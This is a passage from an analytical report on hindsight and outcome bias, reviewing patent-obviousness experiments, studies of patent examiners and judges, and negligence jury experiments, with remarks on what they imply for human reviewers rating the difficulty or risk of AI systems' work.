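It is harder to conclude that the test had no effect in court, because the participants had only read a description of it. A judge who applied it had to identify a reason for combining the earlier inventions, and the Federal Circuit could reverse the decision if the reason was missing. Having to produce evidence may change decisions even when advice to think differently doesn't. Zura's second post on the study reports that Mandel wanted to keep the test as a "second-best" option, partly because it might help with complex technology that his simple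 scenarios did not cover. His first choice was to have jurors judge obviousness before they learn what the invention is.

### Did the two groups answer the same question?

Lunney and Johnson first object that Mandel worded the question differently for the two groups, asking the foresight group whether "a solution" was obvious and the hindsight group whether "this solution" was. They argue that the foresight group had to decide both whether any solution existed and whether it was obvious, while the hindsight group already knew that one existed.

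Taken literally, though, the change of wording should have reduced the shift. If this particular solution would have been obvious, then some solution would have been, so the foresight group should have said "obvious" at least as often as the hindsight group. Instead, it said "obvious" much less often. Lunney and Johnson could answer that people don't treat the question logically, and that someone who can't think of a solution will probably say that none is obvious. That is plausible, but it is also close to a description of hindsight bias, since people who can't think of a solution call it obvious once they read it.

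They also object that Mandel gave participants too little information. In a trial, the inventor's lawyer describes the failed attempts and long hours behind the invention, while the other side explains how earlier technology led to it. Mandel's participants had a page of text about a field they might know nothing about. The invention may have been the only information they understood well, so they would naturally rely on it.

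This makes the experiments less informative about trials but could make them more relevant to AI, because many people who rate a solution's difficulty have only the problem, the solution and perhaps a paragraph of background. If having little information increases the shift, those ratings are the most worrying.

### A difference or a bias?

Lunney and Johnson's most important objection is that a difference between two groups does not show which group is wrong. They define bias as a departure from the true value. If the marked baseball was obvious, the 76% who said so in hindsight were right, and most of the foresight group were mistaken.

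To judge whether Mandel's hindsight or foresight results were closer to the right share of "obvious" answers, Lunney and Johnson looked at how the courts had ruled on the two inventions. In the baseball case, the jury declined to find the invention obvious. The trial judge overruled the jury, and an appeal panel restored the verdict by two votes to one. In the lure case, the trial judge found the invention obvious, and an appeal panel reversed that decision by the same margin. In each case, two judges thought the invention obvious and two did not think it had been proved so. Lunney and Johnson infer that the right share is between 50% and 70%, closer to Mandel's hindsight results than to his foresight results.

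They admit that this comparison is not entirely satisfactory, since the court decisions already reflected the legal rules whose value is in dispute. Every one of those judges had also seen the invention, so their opinions are hindsight judgements too and can't serve as an independent check on hindsight. In addition, the courts applied a different standard from the one used in the experiments. A challenger has to prove obviousness by clear and convincing evidence, so a judge could think an invention probably obvious and still uphold the patent.

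Lunney and Johnson give a separate, economic reason to welcome hindsight. If patents depended on how hard a project looked at the start, a company whose project proved unexpectedly hard would get no patent and might abandon the work, while a company whose project proved unexpectedly easy would get a patent for something it would have done anyway. Judging the project by how hard it turned out to be avoids both mistakes. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* makes the more general point that an outcome can be useful evidence about the decision that came before it.

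The argument is sound, but it favours information about the search, and the finished invention may contain very little of that. Lunney and Johnson recognise the danger themselves when they discuss Judge Giles Rich's image of an inventor in a workshop with all the relevant prior art hanging on the walls. If the walls hold only the documents that turned out to matter, connecting them looks trivial. They argue that the walls must also hold the unhelpful documents, but it is unclear whether a person who already knows the solution can put those back.

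Mandel's results can't establish the true value either, but they show that the two groups can't both be well calibrated, because both were judging the same problem as it stood before the invention existed. In the puzzle study by Loewenstein and colleagues, solvers' actual times gave a rough true value, and the predictors who had the solution were further from it. But those solvers were students, like the predictors. With engineering problems, lay people might make the opposite mistake and think a routine job impossible, in which case seeing the answer could bring them closer to the truth.

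### The toothbrush experiment

To test their objections, Lunney and Johnson wrote a new scenario. An inventor wants an inexpensive toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss does, and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush. Separate groups of students answered under four conditions:

| What the students had before answering | Share who said "obvious" |
|---|---|
| The problem only (foresight) | 48% |
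| The problem and the real design (hindsight) | 70% |
| Four possible designs, one of them real | 38% |
| The same four designs, after writing down an idea of their own | 58% |

The hindsight shift was 22 points (*p* = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time). As described, both groups answered about "a solution", so the change of wording can't fully explain Mandel's results. The shift is smaller than any of his. That could be due to the wording, but the problem was also different, and nearly half the students already thought it had an obvious solution.

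In the four-design conditions, students learned that an inventor had developed and patented one of the designs and that nobody had developed the other three. They did not learn which was which, and they rated each design separately. The real design was called obvious by 38% of them, which was not significantly different from the 48% in foresight (*p* = 0.419). Lunney and Johnson concluded that this partial hindsight had not shifted the students' judgments.

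When students first wrote down how they might solve the problem, 58% called the real design obvious, which was not significantly different from the 70% in full hindsight (*p* = 0.298). Lunney and Johnson argue that lay people find technical problems harder than a skilled person would, and that either working on the problem or seeing the solution corrects this, so the two groups gave similar answers. If they are right, hindsight shifted students' judgments by about the right amount.

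### Does 58% differ from the foresight figure?

The article doesn't report a test comparing the 58% for the group that wrote down ideas with the foresight figure of 48%. It gives 50 people for each of the four-design groups, and assuming 50 in each of the other two reproduces all of its published *p*-values. With those group sizes, the article's statistical test gives a *p* of about 0.42 for 58% against 48%. The group that wrote down ideas is therefore no easier to distinguish from the foresight group, which is 10 points lower, than from the hindsight group, which is 12 points higher.

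This result settles little because the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from foresight runs from about 10 points below to 29 points above, and the interval for the difference from hindsight runs from about 31 points below to 7 above. Writing down an idea could have left people at the foresight level, moved them to the hindsight level, or put them anywhere in between.

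A non-significant result means that the study did not detect a difference between two groups, not that the groups are the same. The four results, in order, are 38%, 48%, 58% and 70%. No neighbouring pair differs significantly, but 38% and 70% clearly differ (*p* of about 0.002). That would be impossible if "not significantly different" meant "equal", because all four results would then be equal.

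The study was also too small for the conclusions Lunney and Johnson draw from its null results. If the true shares were 48% and 70%, an experiment with 50 people in each group would find a significant difference only about half the time. Detecting a 10-point gap four times in five would take about 400 people in each group. Similarly, Mandel's results rule out the idea that a warning obviously solves the problem, but they don't show that it has no effect.

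Other features of the four-design conditions make the 38% difficult to interpret. The real design was always second on the list. Without the writing task, 90% called the first design obvious, 38% the second, 16% the third and 6% the fourth. After the writing task the figures were 56%, 58%, 18% and 48%. The fourth design rose from 6% to 48%, although nobody had received any new information about it. Lunney and Johnson suggest that people who know a solution exists may seize on the first one they read. If so, the real design might have scored far more than 38% at the top of the list. (There is also a small discrepancy in the results. With 50 students, the percentages after the writing task imply 90 "obvious" answers in total, but the article gives 80.)

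The comparison between 38% and 48% also has the fault that Lunney and Johnson found in Mandel's work. The foresight group judged whether "a solution" was obvious, while the four-design groups judged particular solutions. In the first of those groups, 90% of students called the first design obvious, so at least 90% thought some proposed solution was obvious. Compared with 48% in the foresight group, that looks like a very large hindsight shift, but this comparison is flawed too, because a student could call a design obvious without believing it would work.

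A footnote may be more informative about hindsight than the main comparisons. Of the 50 students who were asked to write down an idea, 13 left the space blank or wrote that they could not think of one. Minutes later, all 13 called at least one of the four designs obvious, and seven of them (54%) said this of the real one. Some may have skipped the task out of boredom, and others may have reasoned that a dental engineer would succeed where they had failed. But if the others who called the real design obvious did so for similar reasons, the 58% is not a reliable estimate of what skilled people would have found.

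The effect of the writing task also seems to conflict with the anagram study by Hom and Ciaramitaro, in which people who had tried to solve the anagrams judged them harder than did people who had only seen the answers. With the toothbrush, the students who first tried to solve the problem called the real design obvious more often than the other students did (58% against 38%, *p* = 0.07). Chance or the order effects could explain this. Or some students may have written down something like the patented design, which would have been a good reason to call it obvious. The article reports that 37 students wrote an idea but not how many of those ideas matched the real design. That number would have been more useful than any of the ratings because it would have measured how often people found the solution.

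### What both sets of experiments support

Lunney and Johnson set out to challenge Mandel's work, but their simplest comparison reproduced his main result. Across three inventions, lay people who read the solution called it obvious much more often than those who read only the problem. The smallest difference, 22 percentage points, was in Lunney and Johnson's study. A reviewer who sees an AI system's solution before rating its difficulty should expect to be biased in the same direction, though these experiments don't show how large the effect would be for a specialist or for a problem that takes months.

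Neither side's data show how obvious the invention actually was. Mandel defines obviousness as a probability, so it could be measured by giving the problem to people who do have ordinary skill and counting how many solve it. If 100 pitching coaches spent a week on the baseball problem and 70 came up with a marked ball, the mock jurors who had seen the invention would have been about right, and Lunney and Johnson's defence of hindsight would hold for that case. If only 10 did, even the foresight group would have underestimated the problem's difficulty, and revealing the answer would have made the error several times larger.

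## Are patent examiners and judges less affected than lay people?

The mock jurors in the patent experiments were students, but an AI system's proofs and programs are often reviewed by specialists. Patent examiners and judges are more like these reviewers, because they have professional training and decide many similar cases. There is less evidence on them than on lay people. It suggests that expertise in general gives little protection against hindsight bias, although judges seem to do better on at least one question that they answer by applying detailed rules.

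### How examiners reach a decision

A patent examiner is a technically trained official who decides whether an application meets the legal requirements. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) describe the US process in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* The Patent Office sends each application to a group of eight to fifteen examiners who cover the same technology, and a supervisor assigns it to one of them, largely at random. The examiner reads the application's description of the invention and searches for earlier patents and publications. Examiners therefore know the solution before they decide whether it was obvious.

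To reject an application for lack of novelty, an examiner needs a single earlier document that covers the invention. To reject it as obvious, the examiner starts with a document that covers part of the invention, adds other documents or common knowledge in the field, and decides whether a skilled person would have combined them. Hindsight is a particular danger in obviousness decisions because the application shows the examiner which pieces to look for. In *Combating Hindsight Reconstruction in Patent Prosecution* (2015), Bolt quotes the legal rule against this, which forbids examiners to use "that which only the inventor taught" against the inventor.

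The applicant can then dispute the rejection or amend the application. If the examiner still refuses, the applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the Patent Office, and after that to the Federal Circuit.

### Unfamiliar technology

Inventors who enter an unfamiliar area of technology have many possible paths and little knowledge to help them choose. Tan (2023), in *The Road Not Taken*, argues that this uncertainty is hard to see afterwards. An examiner who knows which path worked may not appreciate that there were once good reasons to prefer another. If so, the less familiar the area was to the inventor, the more likely examiners will be to overestimate how obvious the invention was.

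The earlier five-step example shows why this could happen. A searcher who could rule out two moves at every step, as an inventor in a familiar technology might, needed 16.5 attempts on average, while one who could rule out none needed 512.5. An examiner who judges both searches by the five moves in the finished invention will make a far larger error about the search in the unfamiliar technology.

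Tan studied accepted and rejected patent applications, and hand-collected the text of applicants' objections to obviousness rejections, along with examiners' later reversals. If examiners overestimate obviousness in unfamiliar areas, we would expect them to reject too many applications there and to withdraw more of those rejections when applicants object.

Unlike Mandel's experiments, this study concerns professionals doing their real jobs. But every examiner had seen the invention, so there was no foresight group to compare them with. The data can show where examiners change their minds more often, but not how much seeing the invention raises the share who call it obvious.

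### What a reversal can reveal

A reversal is an indirect measure of hindsight bias because examiners withdraw rejections for other reasons too. An examiner who knows little about a new technology may misread an earlier document. An applicant may narrow the application while arguing against the rejection, so that the examiner approves something different. Examiners may also issue rejections they never firmly believed in. Bolt argues that structural flaws in the examination process press examiners to reject applications at the first review, whatever the applications contain. If so, examiners later withdraw some of these rejections as a matter of routine.

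Counting reversals also misses some mistakes. If an applicant gives up after a wrong rejection, the rejection is never reversed. If the applicant objects, the examiner who reconsiders still knows the invention, so the same bias may lead the examiner to uphold the rejection.

Tribunals sometimes cite hindsight as the reason for a reversal. *Impermissible Hindsight Leads To Reversal Of Obviousness Finding* (2025), by the law firm Oblon, describes one such appeal. A ruling of this kind is a legal conclusion about the examiner's reasoning and doesn't show what the examiner would have thought before reading the application.

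Repeating Mandel's randomised experiment with working examiners could answer the question directly, but nobody appears to have published such a study, so the size of the hindsight shift among examiners is unknown.

### Time pressure works in the other direction

Hindsight could lead the Patent Office to reject too many applications by making inventions look obvious, but critics usually complain that it grants too many patents. Frakes and Wasserman's research helps explain how the office could make both errors.

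Examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on an application. That covers reading it, searching the prior art, writing a decision, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. The Patent Office allows fewer hours as examiners rise in rank:

| Field | Hours at grade GS-7 | Hours at grade GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Compound tools (one of the least complex fields) | 19.7 | 10.2 |
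| Artificial intelligence (one of the most complex) | 45.1 | 23.4 |

Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners through these promotions, using records of more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Comparing examiners' decisions with their own earlier ones removes lasting differences in strictness between examiners. The researchers could also separate the effect of having less time from the effects of higher pay and longer experience, because some pay rises didn't change the time allowed per application and promotions came after different lengths of service.

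When examiners had less time, they searched less, made fewer obviousness rejections and granted more patents. In a later version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14, as review time fell by about half. They also give this as a relative increase of 15% to 28%, which implies a starting grant rate of about two-thirds.

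The burden of proof is on examiners, who must grant a patent unless they can set out a reason to reject it. An examiner who thinks an invention looks obvious but runs out of time to find the right documents therefore has to grant the patent. This works against any tendency to over-reject, so a high grant rate does not show that examiners are free of hindsight bias.

Promotion also reduces supervision, since examiners at GS-14 can sign off on their own decisions. Frakes and Wasserman think the loss of time matters more, but weaker supervision could explain some of the increase in grants.

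Frakes and Wasserman also assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly when they conclude that hurried examiners grant invalid patents. But a longer search, guided by the invention, could give examiners more material to argue in hindsight that the invention was obvious. As evidence against this objection, Frakes and Wasserman found that after examiners were promoted, the inventors whose patents they granted were less likely to also obtain patents from the European and Japanese offices, which spend more resources on each application. However, European and Japanese examiners also read the invention before deciding, so their decisions can't show whether it would have seemed obvious beforehand.

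### Do technically trained tribunals find fewer inventions obvious?

Mandel compared decisions by the appeal board, whose judges generally have technical expertise, with decisions by federal judges, most of whom have none. He started at the end of 2015 and worked backward until he had 100 decisions of each kind or reached March 2013, when a new patent law took effect.

| Tribunal and type of case | Decisions | Share held nonobvious |
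|---|---|---|
| Appeal board, rejected applications | 100 | 37% |
| Federal Circuit, rejected applications | 41 | 10% |
| Appeal board, challenges to granted patents | 100 | 21% |
| District courts, infringement cases | 100 | 58% |
| Federal Circuit, infringement cases | 56 | 54% |

If technical training reduces hindsight bias, the board should hold inventions nonobvious more often than the courts do. It did so for rejected applications, holding 37% nonobvious compared with the courts' 10%. But in challenges to granted patents, the board held 21% nonobvious, while district courts held 58%. Mandel concluded that the data offered some potential support for a slightly smaller bias among technically trained people.

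Even that may be too generous, because only applicants who lose at the board go on to the Federal Circuit. Suppose examiners were wrong in 44 of 100 obviousness rejections, and all the applicants appealed. If the board caught five in six of these mistakes and made none of its own, it would overturn about 37 rejections and leave 63, about seven of them wrong. A court exactly as good as the board would then overturn about six of the 63, or 10%. These error rates are invented, but they reproduce Mandel's figures without any difference in hindsight bias between the board and the court.

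Mandel thought that some additional effect remained if this filtering was about equally strong at each stage. The example shows that filtering alone could explain the gap. The Federal Circuit may also hesitate to overrule the board on technical matters, which could explain part of the gap. With only 41 cases, the court's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%.

The figures for granted patents are also hard to interpret. Challengers at the board have to show only that obviousness is more likely than not, while those in court need clear and convincing evidence. Mandel doubted that this difference could explain such a large gap between the board's figures and the courts'. But the two tribunals also hear different cases, so the gap doesn't show that technical training makes hindsight bias worse.

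Another of Mandel's comparisons suggests that inconsistency may be a bigger problem than bias. The patent appeals board overturned 37% of the obviousness rejections that applicants appealed, and district courts found 42% of the patents before them obvious, although examiners had approved them. Tribunals therefore disagreed with examiners about equally often in both directions, whereas one might expect more wrong rejections than wrong grants if hindsight were the main source of examiners' mistakes. The comparison is rough, because district judges also know the invention and hindsight may inflate the 42%.

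Frakes and Wasserman (2023) report that more than 8,000 US patent examiners made more than 600,000 decisions in the 2017 fiscal year, and that the patent office has come under growing scrutiny for inconsistency. Consistency is hard to achieve at this scale, and a legal standard that nobody has defined precisely probably makes it harder.

Mandel also tested whether technical experts agree with each other more than with lay judges, and found that they did not. The board agreed with examiners in 63% of the appeals from rejected applications, while the Federal Circuit agreed with the board in 90%. These figures are weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because filtering and deference also affect them, but they do count against the idea that technical training leads people to the same answer.

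### How much could familiarity help?

For a more direct estimate, Mandel used the meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham. It found that hindsight bias was about 0.2 standard deviations smaller among people familiar with a task, either because they had done it before or because they were experts in a relevant area.

Mandel calls this improvement small. Compared with the average effect in the same meta-analysis, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35, it isn't. A reduction of 0.2 would remove more than half of an effect that size. (The 0.2 comes only from cases in which the event happened, so the two numbers don't match exactly.)

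But the effects in Mandel's own experiments were much larger. The pooled baseball result was a *d* of roughly 1.0. Subtracting 0.2 would lower the hindsight shift only from 37 points to about 30, and a reviewer with that much bias would still be a poor judge of difficulty. This calculation assumes that familiarity reduces large and small effects by the same amount, which nobody has shown for patents.

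Expertise can also change a judgement without reducing bias. As Mandel points out, an expert may recognise that an impressive-looking step is routine, or may notice a leap that a lay person would miss. So if experts call more inventions obvious than lay people do, they could be more biased or better informed.

### Two experiments on judges

Researchers have used randomised experiments to test judges, whose expertise is legal rather than technical. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave judges a scenario about a lawsuit under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue officials for violating their rights. The judges learned how an appeal court had ruled and then said which ruling had been most likely. Mandel reports that knowing the outcome shifted the answers of 24% of the judges, and he quotes the researchers' conclusion that judges showed the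 bias "to the same extent as mock jurors and other laypersons".

That 24% is at the bottom of the range Mandel gives for legal judgements outside patent law. But the mock jurors in the other experiments read different scenarios, so we can't tell from these figures whether judges would do better than lay people on the same case.

Ten years later, the same three researchers published *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), which found less hindsight bias in judges' rulings than their earlier study had. Probable cause is the evidence that US police generally need before they search someone's property. A judge may assess it before a search, when the police request a warrant, or afterwards, when a defendant asks the court to exclude what the police found. The legal standard is the same both times, but in the second case the judge knows that the search succeeded. In the study, judges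 who knew this made about the same rulings as judges who didn't.

One likely reason is that courts have decided many disputes about searches. A judge can assess whether an informant was reliable, or whether an officer's observations resemble those in an earlier case, without estimating how likely the search was to succeed. In the 2001 experiment, the only task was to estimate likelihood.

Judges may also have learned that a search's success does little to show whether it was justified. Defendants ask courts to exclude evidence only when the police have found some, so nearly every search that judges review in this way was successful, whether or not it was justified. Patent examiners are in a similar position, since every application contains a solution, but they don't have equally detailed rules to use instead.

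These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the two experiments differed in more than the amount of precedent. A precise legal test is probably not enough by itself to prevent hindsight bias. Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, for example, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. People who apply the formula after an accident must still estimate that probability, and hindsight can distort their estimate.

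### Which features of expertise carry over to AI evaluation?

Subject knowledge helps most clearly in judging correctness. A specialist is more likely than a lay person to find the false step in an AI system's proof. To help in judging difficulty, the specialist's knowledge has to match the problem closely. Mandel notes that examiners may know the general field of an application without having ordinary skill in its particular technology, and that they spend much less time on the problem than people who work on it. A mathematician who reviews a proof from a neighbouring field is in a similar position.

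If Tan is right, specialists should be especially careful when an AI system reaches a solution by an unfamiliar route. They know less about the alternatives, so they have fewer reminders that the successful route was once one of many. This extends a theory about human inventors, which Tan did not test on AI.

Experience helps if it comes with the right feedback. An examiner may learn that an applicant has contested a rejection, or that the appeal board has reversed it, but not how many engineers would have found the invention on their own. In the puzzle study by Loewenstein and colleagues, the effect shrank as participants learned how other people had performed. Someone who has evaluated 500 AI-generated solutions, but has never seen how long people took to solve those problems, has not had that kind of feedback.

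The experiment on probable cause suggests that rules can protect expert judgement from hindsight bias when they focus experts on facts that the outcome doesn't change. For a mathematical problem, such facts might include how long it had been open and what specialists had already tried. An evaluator who must decide whether a problem was "hard for an expert", with no definition or earlier cases for comparison, is closer to a patent examiner than to a judge reviewing a search.

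Hindsight bias could affect AI evaluation more than patent examination because of the burden of proof. A patent examiner has to grant the patent unless there is a documented reason to refuse, so time pressure can counteract hindsight. An AI evaluator may be able to write "easy" without giving any reason, in which case time pressure wouldn't counteract it.

Adding more experts reduces random error but not a bias they all share. If 16 reviewers make independent random errors of similar size, averaging their estimates cuts the random error to a quarter. But if all 16 have read the solution and each underestimates the time a specialist would have needed by 20 hours, the average will also be 20 hours too low.

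## Does knowing that harm occurred distort judgements of risk and blame?

People who review an AI system's work sometimes have to judge its dangers, often after something has gone wrong. Jurors face the same task in negligence cases, where they must decide whether a defendant took reasonable care given what the defendant could have known before the accident. In experiments on a flood and a train crash, learning of the accident raised the share of mock jurors who decided against the defendant by about 34 percentage points. Part of such a shift can be reasonable, because an accident is evidence about the risk.

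### The flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a 30-minute slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. The foresight group acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether the city should pay an operator to watch the bridge in winter, when no boats used the river but ice or debris might lodge under the bridge and dam it. The hindsight group acted as jurors and heard that the city had decided against hiring an operator, that a loose barge had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and that the owner of a flooded bakery was suing.

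The same six witnesses testified in both versions. A meteorologist said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose during the past ten winters, while a retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood about $1,000,000. Under Learned Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%, and participants were instructed to decide by that threshold.

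In the foresight group, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 57.7% of the hindsight group held the city liable for not hiring the operator. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the 95% confidence interval for this 34-point difference is wide, from about 8 to 59 points.

A third group heard the trial with a debiasing instruction, in which the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways the flood might not have happened. Of this group, 56.0% still found the city liable. Because the groups were small, the instruction's true effect on that share could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of 29 percentage points to an increase of 25. Kamin and Rachlinski noted that in the studies where similar methods had worked, participants had to state reasons for other outcomes, not just imagine them. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, argues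 that such warnings fail because they come after people have heard the facts.

Participants' beliefs about the flood changed much less than their verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski's averages for each verdict imply an overall probability estimate of about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. This four-point rise was enough to shift the verdicts because it crossed the 10% threshold. With a threshold of 30%, the same rise might have changed hardly any verdicts.

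The participants may also have decided whom to blame first and then chosen a probability to match. Among those who decided against the city, the average estimate was 15.9% in foresight and 17.8% in hindsight, not a significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski accepted that their data can't rule this out. To make the trial match the committee hearing, they also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, which may have enlarged the shift.

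### The railway experiment

Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), used a larger and more representative sample of 277 citizens. In the test case, a federal safety board had ordered a railway to stop running freight trains on a section of track until the company improved it. The foresight group decided whether to lift the order. The hindsight group learned that the trains had kept running, which was legal because the order had not yet taken effect, and that an accident had then polluted a river. They decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation to punish and deter reckless conduct.

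| Case | Against the defendant in foresight | Against the defendant in hindsight | Hindsight shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 24% | 58% | 34 |
| Flood, with debiasing instruction | 24% | 56% | 32 |
| Railway | 33% | 67% | 34 |

*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) seems to describe the same experiment, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent evidence. Judges who read the railway case shifted by only 10 points. The evidence of hindsight bias in negligence decisions is clear for students and potential jurors but "sparse and mixed" for judges, according to a passage quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

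The two groups in the railway experiment answered different questions. To award punitive damages, the hindsight group had to find that the company had consciously disregarded a grave danger. The foresight group had to meet a much lower standard to keep a safety order in force. If participants had applied both standards correctly to the same beliefs about the track, fewer should have decided against the railway in hindsight than in foresight.

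The jurors' verdicts were also hard to justify by comparing costs. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million. Among hindsight participants, 68% ruled against the railway when they read that the accident had caused $24 million of damage, and 66% did when they read that it had caused $240,000. Even if the accident had been certain, preventing $240,000 of damage wouldn't justify a repair costing almost ten times as much. A juror could reply that the accident might easily have been worse, but most jurors probably didn't compare the costs at all.

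The foresight group may have been too lenient. Its members put the chance of an accident at 34% on average, and two-thirds of them still let the trains run. If an accident would cost $24 million, a 34% chance of one means an expected loss of about $8 million, well above the cost of the repair. The group didn't know what an accident would cost, but its decisions are still a poor standard of accuracy.

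### Therapists and violent patients

Susan and Gary LaBine (1996) gave participants case histories of therapists treating potentially violent patients. Some participants read that the patient later became violent, some that the patient harmed nobody, and some read nothing about the outcome. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, reports that those who read about violence rated it as more foreseeable than either of the other groups did. They were also more likely to conclude that the therapist had failed to take reasonable precautions, even though the therapist had taken steps such as alerting the police.

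The LaBines suggested that hindsight may have influenced a real court decision, *Davis v. Lhim*. A psychiatric patient was firing a shotgun in his aunt's house and killed his mother when she tried to stop him. The court held that the psychiatrist should have foreseen the danger to her. The only record of a threat was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". The note looks like a warning after the killing, but many other patients' files may contain a similar line.

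### Blame without a change in the estimated risk

Outcome bias can make people blame a decision-maker even if their estimate of the risk stays the same. In an experiment by Baron and Hershey (1988), participants read that 8% of patients died from a certain heart bypass operation, then rated a surgeon's decision to operate. Those who read that the patient survived rated the decision more favourably than those who read that the patient died.

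All participants were told that the operation carried an 8% risk of death, so they did not need to estimate the risk. If 100 surgeons correctly decide to operate on 100 such patients, about eight patients will die. Anyone who judges the decisions by their results will condemn about eight good ones. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) quotes Baron and Hershey's premise that information available only after a decision "is irrelevant to the quality of the decision".

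The two biases need different corrections. If jurors overestimate how likely a flood seemed, a forecast written before the flood could correct their estimate. But if they accept the forecast and still blame the city, showing them the forecast again won't help.

Matt Groebe, a doctoral student in psychology, adapted the flood case for an experiment he described in The Jury Expert, and found a sign of outcome bias. Among participants who judged the risk without knowing of a flood, 41% wanted the city to hire an operator. Among mock jurors who read a full account of the damage, 95% found the city liable. Yet the groups' estimates of the chance of a flood did not differ significantly. The article doesn't give the number of participants, so a modest difference in the estimates could have gone undetected. But a difference as small as the one in the original study would hardly explain a 54-point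 gap.

The severity of the harm should affect compensation, but it often affects blame too. Peters describes a study in which anaesthesiologists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Ratings of "appropriate" care fell by 31% when the anaesthesiologists read that the injury was permanent rather than temporary. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, also cites evidence that mock jurors used the severity of an injury to decide liability. In the railway experiment, however, a hundredfold difference in damage had no detectable effect.

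In a second experiment, Groebe didn't tell mock jurors how much damage the flood had done. He asked some to write about the most likely damage and others about the most severe. In the first group, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% in the second. However, the second group had first read about a recent disastrous flood in Nashville, which could have made floods seem more likely as well as more harmful.

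### When is an accident good evidence of carelessness?

Careless people have more accidents, so an accident is a reason to suspect carelessness. Suppose that half of all operators are careful and have an accident on 1% of their jobs, while the other half are careless and have one on 10%. If 1,000 operators of each kind do one job, we can expect 10 accidents among the careful ones and 100 among the careless ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, puts the chance that an operator who had an accident is careless at:

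(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.055 ≈ 91%

A juror who raises their estimate of the chance of carelessness from 50% to 91% after one accident has therefore reasoned correctly. A job without an accident is much weaker evidence, and should lower the estimate only from 50% to about 48%.

How much an accident should raise a juror's estimate of the chance that the operator was careless depends on facts that jurors rarely have. If careful operators had accidents on 5% of jobs instead of 1%, one accident would raise that chance only from 50% to 67%. If one operator in ten were careless instead of half, it would rise from 10% to 53%.

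The number of jobs matters even more. If the original rates apply and an operator has done 100 independent jobs, a juror who learns only that there was at least one accident should put the chance of carelessness at about 61%, because 63% of careful operators would also have had an accident by then. If the juror learns that there was exactly one accident, the chance falls below 0.1%, because a careless operator would usually have had about ten. So the same accident can be evidence of carelessness or of care, depending on how many jobs went well.

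Trials tend to leave out this information. Hastie and Viscusi point out that jurors see a single case in which somebody took few precautions and harm followed, but not the operators who took the same risk without an accident or those who paid for precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Judge Frank Easterbrook described a related problem in an escalator case. A bright red emergency button is easy to find when someone is trapped, but it also attracts children, who may press it and make another passenger fall. The jury sees the passenger who fell but not the people whom a less visible button would have injured, whom Easterbrook called "invisible".

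### What counts as bias?

An update is biased if it is larger than the evidence supports. With the original rates, a juror who after one accident becomes 99% sure that the defendant was careless has updated too much.

A juror who already knows all the facts about an operator's conduct would also be wrong to revise their view of it because of an accident. If a complete recording shows that the operator made every required check, the juror knows that the operator was careful and that this was one of the 1% of careful jobs that end in an accident. Baron and Hershey's experiment comes close to this situation, though a participant might still have suspected that the surgeon had overlooked something about the patient.

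The flood experiment is less clear-cut. Jurors knew what the city had done, so they learned nothing new about its conduct from the flood, but they didn't know the true chance of a flood. A juror might at first think the annual chance is equally likely to be 2% or 15%. The average is 8.5%, below the 10% threshold that would justify an operator. After a flood in the first winter, Bayes' rule gives the higher figure a weight of 15/17 and the lower one 2/17. The average rises to 13.5%, so the juror has crossed the threshold by learning rationally from the flood.

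However, the judge in the experiment had asked for the probability "given the information available at the time", which didn't include the flood. The juror has correctly estimated how high the risk was, but the court asked how high it should have seemed to the city before the flood. The Bayesian argument doesn't justify using the outcome to answer that question unless the outcome reveals something that the city knew or should have found out.

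As in the patent experiments, the hindsight group may still have estimated the risk more accurately. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the chance of anything that hasn't happened yet. They argue that the verdicts would be unfair even then, because courts are supposed to judge defendants by the precautions that seemed reasonable beforehand.

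Showing the original evidence to people who don't recognise the event can show how it looked beforehand. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets receive disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Many Israelis regard the failure to predict that attack as a gross error, but according to Gordon's colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, the cadets fail to predict it year after year. This is an anecdote, and the cadets might share the original analysts' faults, but it is a reason to doubt that the warning signs were as obvious as they now seem.

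### Would a real trial weaken the effect?

Peters argues that lawmakers should not change the law based on these experiments. Real jurors decide cases with serious consequences, hear much fuller evidence, have to explain their views and deliberate as a group. He doesn't expect any one of these features to remove the bias, but thinks together they might weaken it considerably.

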